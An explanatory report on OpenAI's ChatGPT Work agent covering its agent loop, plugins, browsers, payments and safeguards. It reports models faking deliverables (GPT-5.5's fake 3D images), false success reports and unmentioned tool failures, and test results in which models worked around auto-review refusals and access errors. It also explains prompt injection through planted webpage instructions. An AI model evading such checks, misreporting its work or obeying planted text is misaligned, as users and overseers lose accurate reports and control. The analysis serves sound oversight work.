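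The report was less accurate about where the changes would appear. OpenAI changed the website, the mobile apps and the desktop app on the same day, but Criddle had written that the website and mobile apps would come first. eWeek's *OpenAI Reportedly Unifies ChatGPT, Codex, and Atlas in Desktop ‘Superapp’ Push*, another summary from June, described an overhaul that began on the desktop and left the mobile app alone. eWeek was wrong about mobile, since subscribers got Work on phones as well as on the web, but the biggest change was on the desktop, and free users got the agent only there.

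The push towards outside companies' services came more slowly and in a different form. Criddle had mentioned Canva and Booking.com. OpenAI's launch image of the plugin directory showed mainly office software, including Google Drive, Slack, Microsoft Teams and Salesforce, which suited a product for work. ChatGPT could suggest relevant plugins during a conversation, similar to the prompts Criddle described. Restaurant bookings came a month later, and in mid-August some paying users began to see suggestions on the home page based on their past conversations and connected tools. OpenAI seems to have built most of the consumer features the report described, but it put business customers first.

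OpenAI has not reached the last stage of the plan, in which users would stop choosing between modes because the model would understand what they wanted. The first version of the app instead added a menu. Andrew Ambrosino, who leads the app, had called this version only a start, which suggests that he saw the extra buttons as temporary. Brockman was more explicit and promised "zero tabs." Both remarks fit the single agent that Sottiaux described in June, so the plan is probably real and not an excuse for a confusing menu.

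OpenAI's progress towards what Criddle described has been uneven. In October it let Chat decide whether to answer with text, a diagram or an interactive tool such as a calculator, which is a small version of the same idea. But a few weeks earlier it had withdrawn a feature that automatically moved Plus and Pro subscribers from a fast answer to a slower, more carefully reasoned one. Those users now choose how much thinking a question gets. OpenAI may therefore also be cautious about letting the software choose between an answer and an hour of work.

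That choice also affects what users pay for. Since August, people on the free plan have had unlimited text chats, subject to limits on abuse, while Work draws on an allowance and uses more of it for harder tasks. In a merged interface, if the model treated a question as a job, it could use up part of the user's allowance on work they hadn't asked for.

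## How ChatGPT Work carries out a task

When someone gives ChatGPT Work a task, the model reads the request, generates an instruction for an action, such as opening a file, and receives the result before generating the next instruction. It repeats this cycle until it has finished the output, usually a document, a spreadsheet, a set of slides or a small website. This may take a few rounds for a simple request and can take hours for a large project.

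### The agent loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), by an engineer at OpenAI, explains this cycle in detail. It describes Codex and was written almost six months before Work came out. OpenAI built Work with Codex technology, so the outline should apply to both, though some details may differ.

The harness begins by assembling a prompt, which is all the text the model will read. The prompt starts with general instructions, a list of the tools the model can use, a note on which files it may change and when it needs permission, and a few facts about the computer it is working on. The user's request comes last. Instructions from OpenAI and the app carry more weight than the user's.

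The model can then either write a message to the user or request a tool. It cannot open a file itself, so it names the tool and fills in the details, and the harness opens the file. The harness adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends everything back to the model. If the file is missing, the model can read the error and look somewhere else. One Codex tool lets the model write a plan and update it as it works.

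The cycle ends when the model writes a message instead of requesting another tool. The message may be a question or a report that the work is finished. Nothing in this basic loop checks whether the report is true, so the model can end the task by wrongly reporting success.

Each step adds its result to the prompt, so the prompt keeps growing. If 100 steps each add 2,000 tokens, the history reaches 200,000 tokens, but the model would have to process about 10 million tokens in total because each step requires going through the whole prompt again. OpenAI avoids most of that work by reusing its earlier calculations for the part of the prompt that hasn't changed.

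The prompt also has a maximum length, called the model's context window. By late October, the limit for GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the models in Work, was 500,000 tokens, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*. That is very roughly 375,000 English words, but an agent reading mailboxes and spreadsheets could still reach it. When a conversation becomes too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction.

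OpenAI acknowledged in *GPT-6 Astra*, its September announcement of a newer model, that each round of compaction can leave out details, such as why an earlier fix failed. The company introduced an alternative for Codex in which the model keeps notes and can search the earlier conversation.

Users can watch the work, answer questions, change direction and approve important actions. Earlier models sometimes treated a correction as a new goal and dropped the original request. OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra handled corrections better, and that it filled routine gaps itself but asked a question when the answer could change the outcome. This spares users trivial questions, but it also means that the model makes some assumptions without discussing them.

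### What Work takes from Codex

Work and Codex share models and count usage the same way. They differ mostly in what the user sees. Codex users work with folders of code, a terminal for typing commands, and "diffs", which show the lines the agent has changed. Work users describe the result they want and get a document without having to look at the code behind it.

For most people that is a relief, but it removes a way to check the work. A programmer can read the diff and run tests, and if the code crashes, the error message goes back to the model, which can try again. A wrong figure in a budget produces no error message. It looks the same on a slide as the correct figures, and the reader may not know where it came from.

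### In the cloud or on the user's computer

On the web and in the mobile apps, Work runs on OpenAI's computers. It can use uploaded files, websites and connected services such as Google Drive, but it can't directly access the files on the user's laptop. To work with those files directly, the user has to run Work locally in the desktop app.

The difference between cloud and local tasks matters most when the user leaves. A cloud task can continue after they close the laptop, and even a task started by voice can continue in text after the call ends. A local task depends on the computer. OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks* tells users to leave the computer on and the desktop app running for scheduled jobs that need local files, and the same presumably applies to other local jobs. In both cloud and local tasks, an action that needs approval has to wait until the user returns.

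OpenAI warns that even when a task runs locally, it may store messages and other context from the task in the cloud, and advises users to grant access only to the files the task needs. Employers can allow local Work without cloud Work, so some staff may be able to use the agent on their desktop but not start a cloud task from a phone.

### Documents, research and images

At launch, Work mainly produced documents, spreadsheets and slides, which it could base on the user's templates. Since 29 September, users with access to Space have been able to write and edit documents called Pages there, and OpenAI added a slide editor on 16 October. Several people can work on the same deck, ask ChatGPT for changes or make them by hand, and export the result to PowerPoint or Google Slides.

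Since 9 September, Work has also included deep research, which searches many sources to answer a complex question and writes up the findings with citations that users can open to check them. In Work, it can search the user's files and some connected apps as well as the web, and turn the findings into a presentation, a spreadsheet or a website. OpenAI says users have to ask for deep research explicitly or type "@Deep Research", so a general request for a market overview may get a lighter search.

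An agent can generate images as one step in a longer task. For example, an agent making slides can illustrate one of them. In its launch post, OpenAI described a single request that turned customer research into a campaign brief, then marketing material, then versions for different markets. This could save a marketing team a lot of time, but if the agent misreads the research, the mistake can spread to every version.

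### Sites

Work can also make a website or a small web app, which OpenAI calls a Site. Sites suit information that people consult regularly, such as a project tracker or a launch calendar, and ChatGPT can update them when the information changes. The user describes what they want, looks at a preview, and then publishes the Site, with the option to save a version for review first. Since September, owners of eligible Sites have been able to share them with named people outside their organisation and schedule recurring work on them.

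Some Sites look different to each visitor. A dashboard shared in a company's workspace can show information from the visitor's own connected apps if the visitor belongs to the workspace and approves the connection, according to OpenAI's *Managing ChatGPT Sites for your workspace*. The preview uses the builder's own data, according to OpenAI's *Creating and using ChatGPT Sites*, so the builder may see a full and correct dashboard while a colleague with fewer permissions sees one with gaps.

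### Scheduled Tasks

A Scheduled Task lets ChatGPT do a job later without a new request. It can run once, repeat at set times, watch for a change or respond to an event in another app. For example, ChatGPT could check several websites each morning and send a summary, or update a presentation when feedback arrives by email.

On 25 August OpenAI added event-based tasks to Work. Plus and Pro subscribers could have the agent respond to a new Gmail message, a message in a Slack channel or a change to proposed code on GitHub. Each task has a trigger, a condition and a prompt. For a user who wants to sign up for a course, the trigger might be a new email, the condition might be that the email announces the opening of registration, and the prompt might tell the agent to summarise it. At the end of September OpenAI let other supported plugins start tasks as well.

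People on the free plan can have up to three active Scheduled Tasks, each running at most once a day, but they can't have tasks that respond to events. A task created inside a project can't read the project's files, according to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. The desktop app can show tasks that respond to events, but users have to edit the triggers on the web or on a phone.

Users can share a task, but the recipient gets only a copy of the instructions and has to connect their own apps. The Scheduled page keeps the results of past runs, so users can check whether a task has made the same mistake more than once. Users probably read the first report from a weekly task closely, but by the tenth they may look only at the main figure.

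### A budget report from start to finish

One of the first tasks OpenAI suggests for Work is analyzing a month-end budget variance, the difference between what a department planned to spend and what it spent. For example, a marketing manager might ask Work to compare October's spending with the budget, explain the main differences, and produce a spreadsheet and five slides. The figures in this example are invented.

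The harness sends the model the request and the list of tools, which includes the company's Google Drive and Slack. The model writes a plan, searches Drive for the budget, and finds two versions. The one from January allocates $200,000 to marketing for October, and a revision from July raises that to $220,000. The model opens the January file and continues. This is the most damaging mistake in the task because all the later steps build on it.

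Next the model reads the accounts and writes a short program that sorts the spending into categories and adds it up. The total of $230,000 includes $12,000 for a year's software licence. The company's accountants would spread that over twelve months and count only $1,000 in October. The program runs without an error, so the loop continues.

The spreadsheet now shows that marketing overspent by $30,000, or 15%. With the July budget and the licence spread over the year, it would show marketing $1,000 under budget, with $219,000 spent out of $220,000. The arithmetic is correct in both versions.

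To explain the overspend, the model searches Slack and finds people discussing a busy autumn campaign. It then writes on slide three that the campaign caused the overspend. The explanation is plausible, but nobody in the messages mentions the campaign's cost.

Finally, the model compares the slides with the spreadsheet, finds that the numbers match and reports that the work is done. This check would catch a figure copied wrongly onto a slide, but it can't catch the wrong budget, because the slides and the spreadsheet came from the same January file. Even if the manager had mentioned the July revision at the start, the model could lose that detail in compaction during a very long task.

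The manager could have prevented most of this by naming the budget file and asking for a list of sources. A good model might also have prompted the manager to choose a budget, since the choice changes the result, but only if it had identified both. The example supports OpenAI's advice to start with a task one already knows well. A manager who knows roughly what the department spends would probably question a 15% overspend that a new manager might present to the board.

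### The models behind Work

In July, Work used three GPT-5.6 models: Sol, Terra and Luna. Some organisations began to get GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, before a wider release to paying users. OpenAI added GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September, GPT-6.1 Sol a week later and GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol became available in Work on 17 November for Plus, Pro, Enterprise and Edu users. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

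In July, Axios' *Finding your goldilocks GPT-5.6 model* (2026) criticized OpenAI for leaving users to work out which combination of model, reasoning level and subscription suited them. By October, Work had a default setting that put models and reasoning levels on a single slider. This is easier, but OpenAI can change which model and reasoning level each position selects. In late October, some Plus and Pro users were due to be moved from Sol at a lighter effort to Terra at medium effort. People who use the slider may not know that their model has changed.

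### How well the models do real jobs

The Remote Labor Index, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives AI agents freelance projects that people were paid to do. It has 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of professional work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the test, reports that half of the projects took a human at least 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with a professional's, and the main score is the share of projects where the agent's work is at least as good.

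Scores have risen quickly since October 2025, when the best agent got 2.5%. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reported that by July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 6.3%. In November, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 and published a table giving it 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra about 21%. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, but it gave its own Claude Opus 5.5 about the same score as GPT-6 Astra.

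GPT-6 Astra failed to match the professional on almost four projects in five. Many of the projects have little to do with office work, so an agent could fail at most of these and still write a good budget report. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* lists 3D modelling, architecture, animation and audio among the projects, alongside data analysis and web apps.

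Models do better on tests that resemble office work. Mercor's APEX-Agents tests them on investment banking, corporate law and management consulting tasks that take several hours and use Google's office software. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first, with 75.5%, and no OpenAI model in the top five. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of multi-step professional tasks, OpenAI reported a score of 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 53.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost* (2026) reported a further gain of 5.2 points for GPT-6.2 Astra, at less than a third of the cost.

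A high benchmark score doesn't mean that an employer would accept a model's work. GPT-6.2 Astra came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks in fields including finance and law, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). In the same month, the research organisation Epoch AI tried GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models on tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026).

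All these tests measure a model in a particular setup, and none of them tested ChatGPT Work itself. OpenAI notes that its results may differ slightly from those in ChatGPT because the instructions and tools are different. The setup can affect scores considerably. In the July round of the Remote Labor Index, a second agent inspected the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for corrections. Each project had a 24-hour limit and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. ChatGPT Work users may not get that much computing for one job, or a second agent to criticise the work, but they can answer questions and correct the agent halfway through.

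The same round also gave reason to be wary of using AI to check AI work. 新智元 reported that automated judges overrated GPT-5.5's projects almost threefold. In one 3D modelling job, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images of its design, which became obvious only when someone opened the 3D model. A manager who checks the slides but not the spreadsheet could miss a similar problem.

OpenAI's examples are more favorable. In the launch post, the Zapier manager who had reviewed sales leads with Work also credited it with finding more than a million dollars in potential sales. Zapier's business is connecting apps to automate tasks, so its staff were probably better prepared than most. OpenAI also wrote that Work had cut the time its own finance team needed for month-end close and forecasting from days to hours, and that its sales staff had produced a trial version of a product for a customer in 24 hours instead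 of several weeks.

OpenAI selected these accounts, and its employees can ask the people who built the agent for help. The accounts may well be accurate, and the finance example is close to the budget task above, but the post omits how many tasks failed and how long staff spent checking the ones that succeeded.

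## How ChatGPT connects to other apps, websites and the user's computer

ChatGPT can use another service by sending it requests directly through a plugin, using its website in a browser, or clicking and typing in a program on the user's computer. Plugins are usually the most reliable, but they work only with services that have built a connection, and only for the actions that connection supports. When ChatGPT uses a browser or a desktop program, it can attempt almost anything a person could, but it is more likely to make mistakes.

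### Plugins and the Model Context Protocol

According to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*, an app is a connection to an outside service, such as Slack, and a plugin is a package that can contain several apps along with "skills", which are written instructions for a type of task. For example, a plugin for weekly project updates might connect to Slack and to Linear, a project tracker, and include a skill that describes the team's preferred format. Some plugins contain only skills and don't connect to any outside service.

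The connections use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A company that wants its service to work with ChatGPT runs a program called an MCP server, which gives the model a list of tools. Each tool has a name (such as "get_order_status"), a description and a definition of the information it needs. When the model calls a tool, the server sends back the result. Other AI products that support MCP can use the same server.

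Developers must also label each tool to show whether it only reads information, can delete something or affects the outside world. ChatGPT can then treat looking up an order differently from cancelling one. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Plugins*, lists wrong or missing labels as a common reason for rejecting a plugin.

### One request through a plugin

Suppose someone has been using ChatGPT to think up slogans for a dog-walking business and wants Canva to make a flyer. They install Canva from the plugin directory, which is open to every plan. If the plugin needs their Canva account, they sign in to Canva and approve the permissions listed. According to OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper*, these connections use OAuth, a common system that lets a service grant limited access without handing over the user's password.

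The user can then type "@Canva" followed by the request, or just ask for a flyer. ChatGPT uses installed plugins automatically when they seem relevant. The tools' names and descriptions help the model choose, so developers have a reason to exaggerate. OpenAI bans developers from using descriptions to tell the model to prefer one plugin or to disparage another, and gives "pick_me" and "best" as examples of unacceptable tool names. For someone with two design plugins installed, typing "@" is the safer way to get the intended one.

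Canva may receive relevant details from the conversation, such as the slogans. If the user has Memory turned on, it may also receive facts from earlier conversations, such as the type of business, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*. Apps can also see the user's IP address, language and approximate location, so Zillow, a property site, can show nearby houses without asking for a city. Developers are not allowed to request the whole conversation "just in case", but users could still be surprised that something they mentioned weeks ago reached another company. Canva's privacy policy covers the data it receives.

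A connected app may return text for the model, an interactive panel for the user, or both. In an October 2025 demonstration that VentureBeat described, ChatGPT showed a filtered Zillow search with a written explanation, and the user could ask how far a house was from a dog park. OpenAI tells developers to make their tools work without a panel too, since an agent in the middle of a longer task needs the data more than the visual display.

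ChatGPT may also remember what it reads in a connected app and use that information when searching the web. On consumer plans, OpenAI may train its models on this information if the user has left the "Improve the model for everyone" setting on. It does not train on this information by default for business and education customers.

A plugin can fail because the service doesn't offer the action, an employer has disabled it, or the user connected the wrong account. A wrong account may be the hardest of these to notice, since ChatGPT could search a personal Google Drive and report that a work document doesn't exist. In September, OpenAI began letting people on all plans connect several accounts to a plugin, which should help.

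### Built-in browser, Chrome extension and cloud browser

OpenAI withdrew Atlas, its standalone browser, but ChatGPT can still use websites in three ways. One is through the browser inside the desktop app, where the user can watch the agent and comment on the page. OpenAI says this browser does not share cookies or logins with Chrome, so users signed in to a site in Chrome may have to sign in again. The browser suits research on public websites, or checking a website that ChatGPT is building.

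The Chrome extension works in the user's regular browser, with their open tabs and existing logins. OpenAI suggests it for reading an internal dashboard or filling in a form. It also has a chat panel that can summarise a YouTube video or compare several open pages. TechRadar's *I gave ChatGPT access to my mess of open Chrome tabs* found the panel useful for browser clutter. Since the end of August the extension has also worked in Edge, Brave, Opera and Vivaldi.

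ChatGPT Work on the web and on phones uses a cloud browser that runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI, the browser could not sign in to websites or make payments at launch. On 25 August, OpenAI let Plus and Pro subscribers sign in to some sites through it. ChatGPT displays the login page and the user enters their details, which OpenAI says the model never sees. The agent can then continue, but it must ask the user before completing a reservation or payment.

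OpenAI's examples of browser tasks include booking an appointment at a motor vehicle office and filling in passport renewal forms. A government office may never build a plugin, so the browser is the only practical option for many routine tasks. These tasks are easily interrupted, because a site may ask for another security code or block automated visitors altogether.

### Computer use

For programs that have neither a plugin nor a website, the agent can look at the screen and click, type and move files as a person would. On a Mac, the user first installs the Computer Use plugin and grants it two permissions, Screen Recording and Accessibility, which let it see the screen and control other programs. Computer Use can also run as part of a Scheduled Task. OpenAI brought the feature to Windows in May, but the Linux version of the app could not control other desktop programs when it came out in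 August.

Computer use could suit an old accounting program that exports its reports only through a series of menus, but it could fail if an update notice covers the button or the program is slow and the agent clicks too soon. In June, OpenAI added a Mac feature to Codex called Record & Replay for repetitive jobs that are hard to describe. The user performs the task once, and Codex turns the demonstration into a reusable skill.

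### Why a direct connection is usually more reliable

To add a meeting to a calendar through a plugin, the model supplies a title, date and time, and the service returns a confirmation or an error. To do the same on the calendar's website, the model has to find the right button, open a form, pick the date from a small grid and check that the meeting was saved. A redesign of the site can break a method that worked the week before. If the model clicks the wrong date, the site shows no error message, because that date is also a valid choice.

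The chance of failure also grows with the number of steps. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time and can't correct mistakes, it will finish a two-step task 98% of the time but a 30-step task only 74% of the time. These figures are hypothetical, and real agents notice some of their errors, so the actual gap is probably smaller.

A plugin doesn't improve the model's judgment. In the budget example in the previous section, the connection to Google Drive worked, but the model opened the wrong budget.

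In late August OpenAI introduced "site tools", which let a website offer the agent a list of actions to call while the page is open in the desktop app's built-in browser. Vaughan (2026), in *WebMCP Site Tools*, explains that Codex can then call a named function instead of interpreting screenshots and simulating clicks. Site tools use WebMCP, a proposed standard written by engineers from Microsoft and Google. According to *What Is WebMCP?*, a guide by the software vendor Webfuse, WebMCP is meant for tasks on a live page with the user present, whereas ordinary MCP needs no browser.

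Site tools had limited reach at first. Search Engine Journal reported that they did not work with GPT-5.6 Luna or in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, and that WebMCP was a draft outside the World Wide Web Consortium's formal standards process. Website owners also have to add the tools themselves, and some companies would rather keep agents out.

### From the 2023 plugins to one directory

OpenAI first offered plugins in 2023. In January 2024 it opened the GPT Store, a catalogue of custom GPTs, and in October 2025 it tried again with apps that ran inside conversations. The first partners included Canva, Coursera, Figma and Zillow. The Decoder expected the new developer kit to replace the original plugins completely. Willison, a blogger who was at the launch, noticed that OpenAI's presentation did not mention them.

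The app directory followed in December, when OpenAI also began accepting submissions from any developer, as announced in its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). According to the software company Alpic, OpenAI began building a separate collection for Codex in March 2026, starting with 20 integrations. On 9 July it merged the two collections into one directory and called everything in it a plugin, returning to the original name after three years. OpenAI has also begun its planned retirement of custom GPTs, and some Enterprise workspaces lost the ability to create new ones on 26 October.

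At its developer conference, DevDay, on 29 September, OpenAI announced that plugins can now add their own panels and file editors to ChatGPT. People can also use their ChatGPT account to sign in to other companies' products, which receive their name, email address and any profile picture, but not their conversations.

In a limited preview, Plus and Pro subscribers can let an outside app use their ChatGPT allowance. This could help small developers, who would otherwise pay for the model each time someone used their app. Subscribers get no extra allowance, so an app that uses a lot of it could leave them with less for their own work.

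### What partners gain, and which apps ChatGPT suggests

Canva and Booking.com can reach people as they plan a poster or a trip. They also keep much of the relationship with customers, who sign in to their accounts with the partner and normally pay on its website. But OpenAI controls the earlier step, in which ChatGPT suggests an app. Someone who asks for a hotel may see only the suggested travel app and never see a competitor with a better price.

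OpenAI's rules also limit what partners can earn inside ChatGPT. As of August, plugins could sell only physical goods. Canva, for example, could tell users that a feature needed a different plan, but could not sell them the subscription or link to a checkout page. It was unclear whether plugins could sell hotel rooms, which are not physical goods, because the ban was on "digital products or services". The same rules prohibited plugins from making investment trades. By November, however, OpenAI allowed some financial plugins to offer trades to adults in the US, who have to confirm each one with the provider.

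Partners are not allowed to show advertisements, charge ChatGPT users extra or offer a worse version of a feature than the one on their own site. Bloomberg found in March that companies were restricting their apps in ChatGPT. The ban on worse versions only partly solves this problem, because a company can apparently still leave a feature out.

ChatGPT can suggest plugins that the user hasn't installed. According to OpenAI, those with "strong real-world utility and high user satisfaction" may qualify for suggestions or a better place in the directory. Since 21 August, the directory's rankings on the web and on phones have favoured plugins that people keep using after installing them. This should push novelties down the list, but it may also favour Slack, which people open every day, over Booking.com, which most people need only a few times a year. New plugins have no record of continued use.

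There is little public evidence on how much people use partner apps, and most of it suggests low use. App makers told Bloomberg that their apps had got off to a slow start, but they were describing the period before the redesign, and plugins are easier to find now that they have a place in the sidebar. The August change to the rankings suggests that OpenAI had seen people install plugins and then forget about them. People probably use connections to email and office software more, because ChatGPT Work needs them for many of its tasks.

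### Buying things in ChatGPT

Shopping is the best-documented part of the partner business, and OpenAI's first attempt at it went badly. In September 2025 the company launched Instant Checkout, which let people buy from Etsy sellers without leaving the conversation. This was probably the closest ChatGPT has come to working like WeChat. Fortune (2025) reported that more than a million Shopify merchants would join "soon".

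By early March 2026, only about a dozen Shopify merchants were selling through AI tools of any kind, according to Retail Systems' *OpenAI to pivot from ‘Instant Checkout’ ChatGPT feature months after launch*. *OpenAI Pivots From Instant Checkout to an App-Based Shopping Model Inside ChatGPT* (2026), from the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, reports that fewer than 1% of shoppers completed a purchase with the buy button, against an industry average of 3% to 4%. The comparison is a little harsh, since people who ask a chatbot about a product may be further from buying it than people already in a shop. Still, several people involved with the programme said that it did not drive sales, according to Modern Retail's *Digital Marketing Redux* (2026).

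OpenAI conceded in *Powering Product Discovery in ChatGPT* (24 March 2026) that Instant Checkout had not been flexible enough. It said it would let merchants use their own checkouts and concentrate on helping people find products. Shopify's merchants now complete sales in their own online stores. Walmart built an app inside ChatGPT with its own accounts, loyalty scheme and payments. Walmart executive Daniel Danker had called Instant Checkout "a very temporary moment in time", according to Retail Insight Network. In August, OpenAI's developer rules still listed a test version of Instant Checkout for selected marketplaces.

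OpenAI returned to payments on 13 November with ChatGPT Wallet. At first, it works through dots and only for Pro subscribers in the US, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* that the user adds a card once, then checks the items and total before each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number for the payment, so neither the agent nor the shop sees the real one. The shop still sets the price and handles delivery and returns, and OpenAI takes no cut for now.

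According to *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026), OpenAI eventually wants people to set spending limits and leave the buying to the agent. Unlike Instant Checkout, Wallet in principle lets the agent pay at a shop's existing checkout, so the shop doesn't have to build a special connection.

An agent can still only buy from a shop if the shop's website allows it. OpenAI warns that websites may block agents by accident and that fraud checks may reject legitimate purchases, and it has published a guide to help businesses avoid both. Other companies are blocking agents on purpose. Amazon does not let them buy on its site, and in the week of Wallet's launch United Airlines said it would stop them booking tickets. Steele reported that United's policy also covers agents that book through travel agencies and aggregators.

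## Permissions, safeguards and what can go wrong

An agent with access to someone's email, files and accounts can cause trouble that an ordinary chatbot cannot. It may send a mistaken email before the user notices. It also reads text from strangers and may treat some of it as instructions. OpenAI has put several checks between the agent and the outside world, though organisations get more of them than individuals do. Its newer models also do much better in safety tests than those that ran ChatGPT Work at launch.

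### Mistakes, private messages and planted instructions

Suppose a piano teacher asks ChatGPT to tell the Hendersons that Friday's lesson is off. If a chatbot addresses the draft to the wrong family, the teacher will probably notice before sending it. An agent connected to the teacher's mailbox could email the wrong family directly.

Agents can also expose private information without misreading anything. OpenAI's Andrew Ambrosino admitted to TechCrunch that the agent might draw on a private message when writing a document. The people who receive the document may not be allowed to read that message, even if the user is. In the earlier budget example, a slide explaining the overspend could repeat what a colleague said in confidence about the campaign's manager. A setting that controls whether the agent can open Slack won't prevent this, because the user wants it to have that access.

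Prompt injection is the risk that an agent will follow instructions planted in text written by someone other than the user. A user might ask ChatGPT to compare three garden centres and recommend one, and one centre's web page might contain an instruction, in small grey type, for AI assistants to rank it first. The agent should treat that instruction as part of the page's content, and perhaps as a reason to distrust the page. If the agent obeys it, the user gets a biased recommendation. The damage can be worse if the agent can also read the user's mail and send messages, because planted instructions could direct it to misuse that access.

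Prompt injection is hard to prevent because the user's request and the web page end up in the same prompt. The model has to learn to follow instructions in the request but treat the page only as information. There are exceptions, since a user may want the agent to follow instructions it finds, such as the steps in a colleague's email.

### The checks an action has to pass

Plugins give an agent access only to accounts that someone has connected. But an agent working in the user's own Chrome browser can also use sites where the user is already signed in, so it may still be able to reach a mailbox after the mailbox plugin is disconnected.

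The next check is approval, for which OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four levels. "Always ask" makes ChatGPT get permission even to read. "Allow read actions" lets it read freely but not change anything, and "Allow low-risk actions" also lets it make minor changes. "Allow all actions" removes the extra prompts. OpenAI warns that this last level is riskier and offers it only for some individual apps or connections, not as a standard setting for the whole account. Someone with two connected mailboxes can give each a different level.

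Some actions may need more review, such as sending a message, making a purchase, changing who can see a file or sharing health or financial details. ChatGPT shows a card with the app and the proposed action, and the user can decline it, allow it once or, in some cases, always allow it. Sometimes ChatGPT refuses the action without asking. People with free or paid personal accounts may get these settings once they install a plugin that contains an app, though the choices vary by account and app. In a managed workspace, the employer's policy may determine when prompts appear, and staff cannot choose "Always allow".

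Whether the agent pauses for approval depends partly on the model's judgment. OpenAI gives the agent a "confirmation policy", a set of written instructions on when to stop and get the user's approval. If the model doesn't classify an action as one of those cases, the agent may continue without approval.

Auto-review uses a separate model to check some of an agent's actions. In Codex, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's report on Astra's safety tests, the reviewing model examines certain commands that would run outside the agent's sandbox, blocks any it classifies as unsafe and instructs the agent not to try anything similar. In Work, according to OpenAI's launch post, it also reviews important actions in connected tools, partly to stop the agent sharing sensitive information without permission. The post lists auto-review among the protections for organisations, but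 Codex, which has it built in, is available on every plan. It is less clear how much of it free users get in Work.

OpenAI tested the reviewer on records of its employees' dots. The company edited the records so that an action the employee had allowed was no longer allowed, and made 30 examples for each of six kinds of problem, such as destructive actions and unapproved spending. The reviewer generally did well, but slightly less well when it was unclear whether the user had given permission.

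Limits on network access help when the earlier checks fail. For example, an agent that has read a confidential spreadsheet can't upload it to an unfamiliar site if its environment blocks the connection. OpenAI lets administrators set these limits for cloud tasks and for agents on employees' computers.

Administrators can also decide which tools their staff can use. On the Business plan they can switch an app on or off for everyone, and on Enterprise and Edu they can also do it by role. Role settings are easy to get wrong. OpenAI's *Managing feature access with role-based access control in ChatGPT* explains that ordinary roles add up, so a person keeps a permission if any one of their roles grants it. Removing a feature from the contractors' role doesn't remove it from a contractor who also belongs to a sales group whose role grants it. A separate setting, Lockdown Mode, can restrict a capability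 even when a role allows it. Blocking an app's live actions doesn't necessarily block information that ChatGPT has already synced from it.

Finally, organisations can use logs to trace what an agent did, such as who received an email it sent, though logs can't undo the action. OpenAI's Compliance API, a data feed for administrators, includes the conversations and actions in Work. For shared workspace agents, it also records every change and run, and administrators can suspend an agent. OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview* adds that eligible customers can connect the logs to their own systems for legal searches, security monitoring and preventing data leaks. Individuals can look back through their conversations with the agent. Since 25 September they have also been able to see a security history, but it covers sign-ins and changes to security settings, not what an agent did.

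### How the models behave in tests

The Astra system card compares GPT-6 Astra with the GPT-5.6 models, which Work used at launch, on tasks in realistic office software, including email, messaging, web browsing and sales tools. OpenAI designed the tasks to be easy to get wrong, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files and complicated permissions, but each could be completed safely. It ran them with and without the confirmation policy, which users get by default.

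| Share of tests with an unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transactions | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised messages | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy helped Sol a lot, especially when money was involved. It helped Astra much less, and Astra did better without the policy than Sol did with it. Astra probably already stopped in most of the situations where Sol needed the reminder. The remaining failures may occur when the model doesn't detect a reason to ask, and a longer list of rules might not help much with those. The policy did not make leaks rarer, which is a little discouraging given Ambrosino's remark.

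OpenAI chose these tasks to provoke mistakes, so the results don't show that 3% of ordinary jobs go wrong. The comparison between models is more useful than the rates, and it means that people who tried Work in July used a noticeably less careful agent than the one available two months later.

Other tests measured how the agent responds when it is blocked. After auto-review refused an action, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, mostly by repeating much the same command. Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an access error from the software itself, Sol looked for another way to finish in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that might have stopped some of these attempts, but 19% is still a lot. Users often want an agent to find a way past an error, so the habit is probably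 hard to remove.

OpenAI also gave both models tasks that normally need a web search, but without a working search tool. Sol's final message failed to mention the problem about ten times as often as Astra's. This difference could matter more than any of the permission settings to someone who reads only the final message.

### Resistance to prompt injection

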